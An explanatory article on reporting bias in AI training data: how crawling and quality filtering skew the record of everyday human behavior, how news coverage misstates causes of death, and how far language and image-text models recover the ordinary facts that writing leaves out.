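# Reporting bias and selection in records of human behavior

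## How does an act become part of a training set?

In artificial intelligence research, reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write, say or show that it happened. The gap matters because much of what AI systems learn about people comes from records people have left, such as web pages, books, photo captions and online video. People record only a small, atypical part of what they do, so a system that treats these records as a representative sample can misjudge how people usually behave and, in turn, what they want. How far the records misrepresent behavior, what a trained model learns from them, and how much a correction can recover are separate questions.

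The AI sense of "reporting bias" goes back to 2013, when Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned whether how often text mentions something reflects how often it happens, as researchers who mined text for general knowledge commonly assumed. Often it doesn't. Web text, for example, mentions murder more than breathing. Epidemiologists, by contrast, use the phrase for study subjects withholding or selectively revealing facts about themselves, such as smoking or sexual history. Critics of research publishing use it for findings being published because of their direction, as when drug trials with positive results appear sooner and more often than trials that found nothing. The AI sense is broader and includes omissions with no motive to conceal, such as people not mentioning that they breathed.

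The base rate of a behavior is how common it is in the population, whether or not anyone records it. Gordon and Schubert, who tried to learn such frequencies from text in 2012, gave the examples of how often people eat a sandwich, go to sleep, write a book or get married. The recording rate is the probability that an act of a given kind ends up in the dataset. It is high for weddings and close to zero for eating sandwiches. Such differences distort the proportions in the dataset. If the rate were equally low for everything, it would do little harm, since a small sample would still show the right proportions. Selection is any process that makes some acts or people more likely than others to enter a dataset. Reactivity is a change in behavior caused by observation or recording.

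### One evening, stage by stage

A nurse gets home at seven, cooks pasta, snaps at her son about homework and apologizes, calls her mother, forgets to take the trash out and goes to bed. On most evenings, none of this reaches any dataset.

Some details of an act go unrecorded because the person doing it never notices them. A cook, for example, may not be able to say afterwards which hand held the pan. Gordon and Van Durme describe knowledge that rarely appears in text because people are born with it or learn it by handling things before they can speak, such as that solid objects keep their shape and that a person cannot grab what is out of reach.

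The nurse will not write down most of what she does notice. Gordon and Van Durme trace this to two pressures on anyone who communicates: the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as the occasion needs and no more, and the wish to be interesting. Rarity alone is not enough, since a scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy but is too trivial to mention. So if the nurse posts anything, it will be about the trash or the quarrel. The expected part of the evening can still appear indirectly in what she writes, because people presuppose things they do not state. The sentence "I forgot the money to buy groceries" is about forgetting, but it also implies that people pay for food.

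Reporting bias also affects images paired with text, because people have to describe them. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that a photo from a stadium is more likely to be captioned "at the game today!" than with a count of the people in it. They searched for spatial words in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, checked samples by hand, and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions actually describe where one thing is relative to another. The omission comes from how people describe the images. When annotators received different instructions for images from the same collection, they mentioned number and position two to three times as often.

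Suppose the nurse films her pasta instead. She wipes the counter first, cuts the moment when the sauce burned, and may never post the clip. This is self-presentation, which means choosing what to show others to shape their impression of oneself. If she does post it, the platform's ranking determines how many people see it. The call to her mother could not enter the training set because it left nothing on the public web.

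Next, a program called a crawler follows links and saves pages. Most pretraining datasets draw on Common Crawl, a foundation that takes roughly monthly snapshots of the open web, each covering two to three billion addresses. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, stress that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl favors sites with high harmonic centrality, a score that rises when other sites can reach a site through few links. In their model, the web has a stable, well-linked core, which every crawl catches, and a short-lived shell, which each crawl catches only in part, so the core makes up a larger share of any snapshot than of the web. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler limited to a tenth of the pages. Visiting sites in order of centrality, instead of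 at random, roughly halved the number of top-level domains (.com, .de and so on) in the result. A personal blog with few inbound links is unlikely to be fetched under such a rule, though a central site may host millions of ordinary people's posts.

Many saved pages contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures it counts in the Common Crawl archive yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. A page with only two lines about the trash would fall below that threshold.

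Filtering removes far more. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto applied standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the text, the fuller set of rules behind the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13%, and the pipeline for the DCLM-Baseline dataset kept 2.1%. Much of the removed text was non-English, duplicated or junk, so these figures alone do not show that filtering skews the picture of human life. The skew depends on how the filter defines quality. Many developers train a classifier to recognize text that resembles a reference collection. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) lists some early choices: GPT-3's classifier used Wikipedia, books and a web collection, and LLaMA's used pages that Wikipedia cites.

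*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web text by topic and format and compares its makeup before and after two popular filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM-fasttext filter selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Share of text (%) | Before quality filter | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
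|---|---|---|---|
| Social life (topic) | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Food and dining (topic) | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

The educational filter removes much of the text from places where a pasta dinner might be mentioned. The other filter raises the share of blogs and comments, so not every filter reduces the share of writing about everyday life. *TBDFiltering* (2026) gives a prompt that instructs a model to rate plain common sense highly, with "To make a sandwich, you need bread" as an example. Other choices exclude private life directly. The cleaning rules in *Reading the News* (2026), a project that trained models on Swedish journalism, remove birthday greetings, wedding announcements and obituaries. Style can also affect selection. According to *Is a Document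 Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score on an educational filter.

Filters also affect whose pages survive. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites where the owners describe themselves, and simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages of people who called themselves "momma", about twice the overall rate. Yet individuals as a group did slightly better than organizations, with one widely used set of rules removing 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. The larger imbalance existed before filtering, because organizations ran three quarters of the websites.

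Developers may one day filter less. In experiments on small samples of the web, Mohri and colleagues found that large models, trained for long enough, predicted text better after learning from the unfiltered sample than from any of five filtered versions. They estimate that the same could be true for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) once training reaches about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Less filtering would restore only the text removed at this last stage, so acts that nobody wrote down would still be missing.

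Video filters also discard most of the raw material, and they tend to select for movement. For *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA cut 35 million hours of raw video into more than six billion clips and kept about 4% of them after tests for visual appeal, amount of motion and overlaid text, among others. *LynnReal-Omni* (2026) reports keeping about 0.6% of the original data by storage size, with a preference for clear motion and coherent events. *Summer-22B* (2026) uses filters meant to select "dynamic, and visually engaging clips", a description that doesn't fit footage of a woman sitting on a sofa with her phone for forty minutes. These rules are sensible for training a video generator or a simulator for robots, but they make the surviving clips poor evidence of how people spend their time.

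### Three ways a record goes wrong

A record may cover an unrepresentative group of people. Gordon and Van Durme retell a story about Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, which at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous because the only people from that era in its files were famous.

A training set may also contain an unrepresentative selection of acts. Even if every adult on earth kept a blog, the blogs would often mention vacations and quarrels but rarely dishwashing. Including more people doesn't fix this, because each person's own account is lopsided.

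People may also act differently when they expect an audience. The nurse sets the table when she films her dinner, which she does not do on other nights, so the video is an accurate record of an unusual dinner. The audience sees the dinner only after the video is published, but the thought of that audience changes the act itself, which is the first stage of the chain. Giving more weight to underrepresented people can help correct for their underrepresentation, provided some of them are in the data. Knowing how often different acts are recorded can help correct for differences in those rates. Neither correction can show what the nurse's dinner would have been like if she had not filmed it.

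### What a model takes from the record

A model's training begins with pretraining, in which developers fit it to a large body of recorded data by having it predict missing parts. A language model predicts the next token. Given "she put the kettle", the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "on" a more likely continuation. This fits the model to the text rather than to the events the text describes, so a model that did this perfectly would reproduce what people write. How often an act appears in that writing depends on both how often it happens (its base rate) and how often people record it when it does (its recording rate). Post-training then adjusts the model with instructions, human ratings or rewards.

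Models learn from video in a similar way. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid patches of video clips and trained a model to predict an abstract description of what the patches contained. The footage shows how the world changes but has no labels for the actions that caused the changes. A clip might show a pan moving, for example, but not what the cook was trying to do. The developers also selected data by choosing how often to draw on each source. YouTube tutorials, at 134,000 hours, supplied almost a third of the training samples, while a general YouTube collection listed at 1.6 million hours supplied less than a fifth.

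Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program a reward and has it work out how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behavior and infers what the agent values, that is, which reward would explain the behavior. If the nurse passes a takeout place every evening and cooks anyway, the method might infer that she values home cooking, or the money saved, more than the time. One evening is weak evidence because people make mistakes, so such methods usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, and treat more frequent choices as stronger preferences. If the data include only the evenings when she cooked, the method will overestimate her preference for cooking.

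Researchers accept these hazards because the alternatives are slow. Gordon and Van Durme recall that earlier attempts to enter common sense by hand, or to ask volunteers for it, created a bottleneck. Assran and colleagues used more than a million hours of internet video for the first phase of training, but less than 62 hours of robot recordings for the phase that needed known actions. Passive records also have an advantage over laboratory data, because the people who made them were not guessing what a researcher hoped to see, although they did make them for other audiences, such as friends, customers or followers.

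### Conduct, values and approval

What a person typically does, what they value and what they approve of can all differ. The nurse usually looks at her phone until past midnight. She values sleep and would give up a good deal for another hour of it. She approves of parents who read to their children at bedtime, though she seldom does it and does not much enjoy it.

A record can misrepresent how often people do something and still show fairly well what they approve of, or the reverse. The many web posts about bedtime stories overstate how often parents read aloud, but they may still be a good guide to what people admire in a parent. A shop's security camera gives a fair count of how many customers hold the door, but it doesn't show whether they think they ought to.

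Selective reporting can also provide evidence of people's values. Gordon and Van Durme argue that people are more likely to report what they care about, even when it is unsurprising. In their example, accounts of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but seldom the number of chipmunks. Such accounts are useless for estimating how many animals died, but they are decent evidence of what the writers thought worth counting. That evidence is limited to people who write and to the concerns they are willing to show.

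## How far does writing misstate how often things happen?

Measuring reporting bias requires two numbers for the same kind of event: how often it happened and how often people wrote about it. Anyone with a large collection of text can count the mentions, but the real frequency is usually unknown because nobody keeps statistics on events like hugs or burned dinners. Gordon and Van Durme therefore looked for cases where the real frequency is obvious or officially recorded and compared it with counts from text. They did not try to estimate how widespread the bias is.

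One set of counts came from Google's Web 1T collection, which lists short word sequences, called n-grams, and how often each occurs in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The other came from KNEXT, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims. In an example from Rudinger (2017), KNEXT derives "A person may have hands" from "The man put his hands in his pockets". It had collected 73 million different claims from newswire, blogs, Wikipedia, old books and other sources.

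Researchers who built such programs tended to treat repetition as a sign of truth, which works up to a point. KNEXT extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse. But in an earlier evaluation, people rated 480 of its claims. Claims extracted more than once got better ratings than claims extracted once, but further repetition made almost no difference.

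### Counts against known facts

Nearly everyone has both a head and a spleen, but in the web text "head" follows "his", "her", "my" or "your" 18.9 million times and "spleen" does so 47,216 times, a ratio of 400 to one. "Gallbladder" is rarer still, at 17,419. Part of the gap comes from figures of speech such as "lose your head" and "use your head", which a count of word sequences can't separate from literal uses.

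Races are a better test. A race with more than two entrants normally has more losers than winners, yet "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Writers may dislike the word "lost", so Gordon and Van Durme also counted neutral wordings such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race", which together appeared only 22,512 times. Academy Award nominees likewise outnumber winners, but "won the academy award" is more than three times as common as "nominated for the academy award".

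For some everyday events, the direction of the bias is fairly clear even without statistics on how often they happen. "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time", but few people are late 15 times as often as they are on time. People breathe in and out equally often, but "inhaled" appears almost six times as often as "exhaled", perhaps because writers also use "inhaled" for smoke, fumes and medicines.

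### Murder and breathing

The most often repeated finding from this work is that text mentions murder more than breathing, but the counts behind it are less clear-cut than that summary suggests.

| Word | Web text | KNEXT claims |
|---|---|---|
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| Inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| Exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |

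In the web text, "murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed", but in KNEXT's claims breathing is more than twice as common as murder. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such differences at least partly to KNEXT's filters. The program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim, because a murderer has to murder someone. This grammatical requirement lowers its count for murder, however often people write about killing.

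The web count has a different weakness, which is that it compares only the word forms "murdered" and "breathed". "Murdered" is both a past tense and a participle, so the count includes "was murdered" and "the murdered man" as well as "he murdered her". "Breathed" misses common wordings such as "breathing", "breathes" and "took a deep breath". A count of every form of both words might well put breathing ahead. The claim is true of these two word forms but doubtful for writing in general.

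Text can understate how often a common event happens relative to a rare one, even if it mentions the common event more. A person breathes thousands of times a day, and most people never commit or suffer a murder. If text mentioned breathing a hundred times as often as murder, it would still understate the frequency of breathing relative to murder by an enormous factor.

### Mentions per crash

Official figures give the real frequency of crashes. Gordon and Van Durme compare United States transport statistics for 2006 with the number of times the web text mentions each kind of crash or accident. The last column shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

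| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles traveled per crash | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | about 7,280 |

Per mile traveled, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, but writers mention plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Someone who judged danger by the number of mentions would think planes were riskier.

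The figure of 7,280 mentions per plane crash comes from dividing mentions across the whole English-language web, including those of crashes in other countries, other years and novels, by the number of crashes in one country in one year. It therefore doesn't measure how often people write about an average plane crash. The same mismatch affects all three vehicles, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual figures. A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, but even this ratio may be too high, because the total of 83 plane crashes probably leaves out small private planes, and including them would lower it.

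Mentions per event also differ from the recording rate, which counts an event only once however often people write about it. A single airline disaster can produce a hundred thousand mentions while thousands of dented fenders produce none. Researchers have rarely measured the recording rate directly. The review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* cites one measurement by Pirkis and colleagues, who found that the media reported only about 1% of suicides in Australia.

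### Why people leave out the obvious

Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers say no more than the occasion needs, explains much of why writers leave out the obvious. Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxim, so if someone says "John came into the room and breathed", they look for a reason the breathing was mentioned and may conclude that John had been holding his breath. Stating the obvious can therefore mislead, and a writer who leaves it out is communicating well.

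Speakers can leave out what their listeners already know, but this works less well for anyone who has to learn about the world from words alone. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives the example of blind people, whose beliefs about the typical colors of animals are consistent with the poor information about color in what sighted people say. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, although *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) suggests that very large models overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

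Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people report, and they support these with examples but do not test them. The most basic is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. Nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because readers already expect the buyer to own the book, but people do write "I crashed my car. It was totaled", because the crash might have left only a dent.

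A second hypothesis is that people mention what they value even when it is unsurprising, which has the opposite effect. Hair color shows both effects. The web text mentions brown hair more often than red, 594,997 times to 382,989, because writers care what people look like and brown hair is common. But red hair is far rarer than that ratio implies, and writers mention it disproportionately often because it stands out. The third hypothesis is that people leave out even unusual facts when they are trivial, like the scratched bicep.

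Their fourth hypothesis is that the bias varies with genre. Sports pages over-report games, while celebrity tabloids and business dailies each over-report other things. If they are right, no single correction factor can work for all text, and the mix of sources in a dataset matters as much as its size. Who does the writing also varies, especially on social media. The last hypothesis covers knowledge so basic that people never put it into words. This includes the physical facts that children learn by handling things and much of what words mean, such as that walking involves moving one's legs.

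### Deaths in the news

Causes of death allow a much fuller comparison than crashes, because governments try to record every death and its cause. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an early study by Combs and Slovic (1979), which examined two newspapers from opposite coasts of the United States in alternate months over a year. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. Homicides therefore got roughly 300 times as many articles per death, and those articles also tended to be more than twice as long. Diabetes, emphysema and several cancers hardly appeared.

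Later work with more data found the same pattern. Isch's *Death in the news* compares deaths from 14 risks with coverage of those risks in several major American publications from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for each death from terrorism. Coverage of a risk rose slightly when more people died from it, but changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

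The newest comparison, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), counts articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website about 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets differ in politics, but their coverage was much closer to each other's than to the death statistics.

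The reliability of these ratios depends on the search terms, which Acisu (2025) lists in full in *Does the news reflect what we die from?* The homicide search also matches articles about assaults and shootings in which nobody died. The terrorism search includes coverage of conflicts abroad, in the year of the Hamas attack on Israel, but the death count covers only the 16 people terrorists killed in the United States. Both choices inflate the ratios, and with so few deaths, the terrorism figure of 18,000 shows little more than that the ratio is very large.

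The evidence that the news neglects chronic disease is stronger. The heart disease search was broad enough to include articles on high blood pressure or cardiology, yet heart disease still received only 2.8% of the *New York Times* coverage, compared with 29% of the deaths. Acisu also reran the searches on more than 200 American news sources. Cancer and COVID-19 received a somewhat larger share of coverage there and terrorism a slightly smaller one, but the overall pattern was similar.

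The bias extends to the habits behind the diseases. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* finds almost no correlation (−0.02) between how underlying causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms rank by deaths and how they rank by media attention. Tobacco received the least attention, though it caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017. Poor diet, also a major cause of death, received the most.

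Some of this distortion is stable over time. Singer and Endreny, in *Reporting on Risk*, found essentially no relation between how often hazards appeared in the news and how many people they killed, but hazards with many stories in 1960 tended to have many in 1984 too. A researcher could in principle measure and correct a stable bias.

Whether an event is recorded also depends partly on chance. Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. They argue that the only plausible explanation is that the Games crowd out reports of the disaster, and that relief depends on those reports. If so, a flood during the Olympics is less likely to be reported than the same flood a month later, and no correction based on the type of event would account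 for the difference.

The ratios for newspapers do not carry over to a whole training set, because a web crawl also collects patient forums, medical websites and obituaries, which are full of heart disease and cancer. The gap for illness is likely to be smaller in a training set than in news. For most ordinary behavior, there are no comparable statistics to check against.

Slovic and colleagues thought readers might come to share the distorted picture, because people's estimates of how many Americans die from each cause closely tracked newspaper coverage, even after allowing for the true numbers. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original American data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated them only in the American data, and the evidence across all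 three datasets moderately favored no such effect. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates.

The German and Swiss samples had only 45 and 85 people, so the question is still open. But the result makes sense, because readers can compare what the newspaper reports with the lives of their relatives and neighbors, which a program that has only text can't do.

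### Indirect evidence of the ordinary

The text itself offers a partial substitute, since people constantly mention ordinary things while writing about something else. Gordon and Van Durme describe several constructions that a program could look for. In "Both my legs hurt", the speaker is reporting pain, but the sentence presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "both" suggests that this is the normal number. The "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. "The tree had no branches" would be strange to say if trees did not usually have them.

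Some constructions reveal less about what is typical. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue, but not what color they usually are. These constructions don't remove the bias entirely, since references to a "plane that crashed" still far outnumber references to a "plane that landed".

Omissions can also be evidence. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen will usually not add that the person was born in Canada, because readers will assume it, but would probably mention a birth in Egypt. A program that accounts for this habit can treat the missing birthplace as a sign that the person was born in Canada. Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University that used this kind of reasoning to learn rules from text.

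Gordon and Schubert, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, used indirect evidence to estimate how often people do things. Direct statements of frequency are a poor guide because writers tend to give a frequency when it is surprising, as in a report that clashes between students and security forces occurred "almost daily". A complaint such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days" is often more useful, because it makes sense only if people normally sleep more often than that. People don't make the same complaint about two hours, because they don't expect anyone to sleep that often.

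Their program searched news, blogs, Wikipedia and books for three kinds of wording. Complaints like the one about Bob set a lower limit on how often people expect something to happen. Mentions of the last or next occasion set an upper limit, since someone who showers every day would not say "I took a shower last year". Where complaints were lacking, the program used explicit phrases such as "his daily bread" or "every week". It then assigned each activity to a category from hourly to yearly.

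Exaggeration was a problem, because people also say they haven't slept in weeks. For complaints, the program started with the shortest interval and moved to a longer one only if the longer one had at least two thirds as many matches. This kept the few people who claim not to have slept for years from outweighing the many who say days.

The program's estimates were decent but not precise. Two judges rated 200 of its claims, such as that people who regularly drive taxis do so daily or several times a week, on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning toward agreement and being unsure. Labeling every activity "daily" scored worse, at 3.06 and 3.51. The judges also thought that 30 of 100 activities the program had marked as not regular could reasonably count as regular.

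Even a perfect version would leave out part of the base rate, because the claims apply only to people who do the activity at all. Counting a behavior in a population requires knowing both how many people do it and how often they do it. For example, the fact that men who regularly play video games do so every day does not show how many men play them.

Complaints also show what people expect, which may differ from what they do. "I haven't slept in two days" correctly suggests that almost everyone sleeps every day. "I haven't been to the gym in a month" similarly suggests that gym members usually go more often, but it may reflect a standard that the speaker and most other members regularly fail to meet.

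## Do language models correct for what writing leaves out?

Writing leaves out much of ordinary life but contains a lot of indirect evidence about it, such as complaints about going two days without sleep. A model trained on billions of sentences might combine enough of that evidence to work out what people leave unsaid. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by comparing models' predictions with independently established facts, such as how often people do things or what color things are.

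### The first test

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They chose actions and events ranging from breathing, blinking and eating to things most people never experience, such as being murdered, and used American statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime. To measure how often text mentions each one, they counted how often its verb follows "person is" or "person" in Google's web n-grams. They also gave the models sentences with a gap, such as "The person is ___" and "All people ___", and recorded the score each model gave each verb.

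They then converted each set of numbers into shares of a total and measured how far those shares were from the real ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. All three models were further from reality than the simple n-gram counts, which scored 2.94. RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 each scored 3.77. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse ones for thinking and breathing. Their main problem was rare events. They gave dying an even larger share than the n-grams did, and RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overestimated murders and arrests.

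Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias in their training text. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the n-gram collection is not the text these models were trained on. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, which has many entries about dead people, so BERT may simply have matched a source that mentions death more often. The test sentences are also a problem, because a writer who begins "The person is" may well be describing a crime or an accident. A good predictor of text should therefore predict "killed" or "missing" there, regardless of what it has learned about how people spend their days.

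The same study tested the "but" sentences that Gordon and Van Durme had recommended as evidence of what people expect. Models had to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, and the best model got 61% right, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. Adding sentences about disappointed expectations usually made the models worse. One model rated it plausible that a cook "ran out of onions" but, unexpectedly, the cook's eyes did not water. It had learned the link between onions and watering eyes but had missed the effect of the word "not".

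The largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and models hundreds of times larger appeared within two years. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with the test sentences also affects later work.

### Green bananas

Color is a cleaner test than behavior because people can say directly what color a banana usually is. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colors. They excluded anyone who did not rate spinach as mostly green. The resulting dataset, CoDa, divides objects into those with a single typical color, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any color, such as shirts.

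In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". More generally, a color word came before 5.6% of the mentions of single-color objects but 20.3% of the mentions of objects that can be any color, such as shirts, because writers specify colors that readers can't guess.

Paik and colleagues tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and none beat the n-grams on single-color objects. Choosing the color that most often precedes the object's name was right 44% of the time, while the models were right 34% to 43% of the time. Models also trained on images did better. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. They also found that images helped, but saw no benefit from larger models. They noticed that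 text can mislead for reasons other than reporting bias. For example, blue is the most common color for penguins in Wikipedia because one species is called the blue penguin.

Liu and colleagues then tested much larger models on CoDa. Their prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", preceded by five solved examples in the version reported below. The figures show how often a model's first choice matched the crowdworkers' most typical color.

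| | Parameters | All objects (%) | Single-color objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book n-grams | – | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 63.1 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9 | 80.8 |

The earlier finding that size made no difference came from models at the small end of this range. As PaLM grew, its ranking of colors moved closer to the crowdworkers' and slightly further from the n-grams'. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest version's errors on single-color objects and considered only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake.

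Two details of the method qualify the result. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM got only 42.6% of all objects right, so much of what it had learned about color appeared only when the prompt made the task clear. And the n-grams covered only a color word directly before an object, while a large model may have memorized longer passages that state the typical color outright. Liu and colleagues raise that possibility, and also suggest that the models may have learned how writers use "most". People often write "green banana" but seldom write that most bananas are green. If so, this is a good way to correct for reporting bias, but it works only when the prompt asks about most bananas.

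### Impossible and unlikely events

Events don't have a single typical value the way an object's color does, so researchers usually test whether a model gives a likely event a higher probability than an unlikely one. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), and others a likely event with an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny").

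On average, five models ranked the possible event above the impossible one 96% of the time, close to the human score of 100%. They ranked the likely event above the unlikely one only 78% of the time, compared with 95% for people. The gap was smaller for larger models, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

Reporting bias is one explanation that Kauf and colleagues offer. Writers describe unlikely events more often than their frequency warrants, which narrows the gap between likely and unlikely events in text, but they hardly ever describe impossible ones. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it didn't measure how often the training text mentions each event. Another explanation is grammatical. "Bought" nearly always follows a person or an organization, so a model can reject the laptop as a buyer by learning how the verb works, but no such rule excludes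 a boy who tutors his nanny.

The models' scores also depended heavily on wording. People rated "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" as about equally plausible, and across many such pairs, their ratings of the two sentences had a correlation of 0.90. The models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.56. The probability a model assigns to a sentence reflects how common its words are as well as how likely the event is.

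Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, exploited this weakness by comparing possible but odd events, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible ones that use a related word, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Every model they tried on this comparison, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, assigned a higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time. In the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, no model rose above chance at any point in training, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

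These models had no training beyond pretraining, and the test compared the probabilities they gave to sentences instead of asking them questions. A current chatbot could easily explain that a brake can't write a parking ticket. The fault comes from how related words cluster in text, so it is also different from reporting bias. But it shows why the probability of a sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of the event it describes.

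Other work from the same year is more favorable. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, found that models' probabilities broadly agree with people's ratings of how likely events are. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations also reflect human judgments of plausibility. These results are compatible with those of Michaelov and colleagues, who deliberately chose sentences in which word association points to the wrong answer. Models can fail on many such sentences and still broadly agree with people overall.

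### What captions omit

Models that combine images and text seem to have an advantage, since a photo of a banana shows its color whether or not anyone mentions it. But these models learn to connect words with images from captions, which also leave things out. Kamath and colleagues used theories of conversation to predict four of these omissions before looking at the data.

People rarely say that a cat is to the left of a dog, partly because it is unclear whose left they mean. They don't count six cats when "a group of cats" will do. They have no reason to mention that a photo contains no parrots, or to add that a ball in midair will come down, which everyone knows. All four kinds of information were rare in LAION's captions once the researchers had excluded phrases like "jeans under $25". By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions.

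They then tested models on choosing the right caption or number for an image. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION to match images with captions, while Molmo and OpenAI's o1 generate text. Pairs of human experts answered every question correctly.

| | Share of LAION captions (%) | Share of Molmo's training text (%) | Random guessing (%) | OpenCLIP, best of five versions (%) | Molmo, 7 billion parameters (%) | o1 (%) |
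|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 | 2.2 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Counting | 1.7 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 64.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 3.2 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 64.7 |
| Time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 97.0 |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". When shown a red car, it ranked captions that mentioned red above those that didn't, even if they contained "not red".

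Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, to see whether scale would help. Models trained with more computation did no better on position or time and barely better on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either, which suggests that the omissions are not unique to English speakers.

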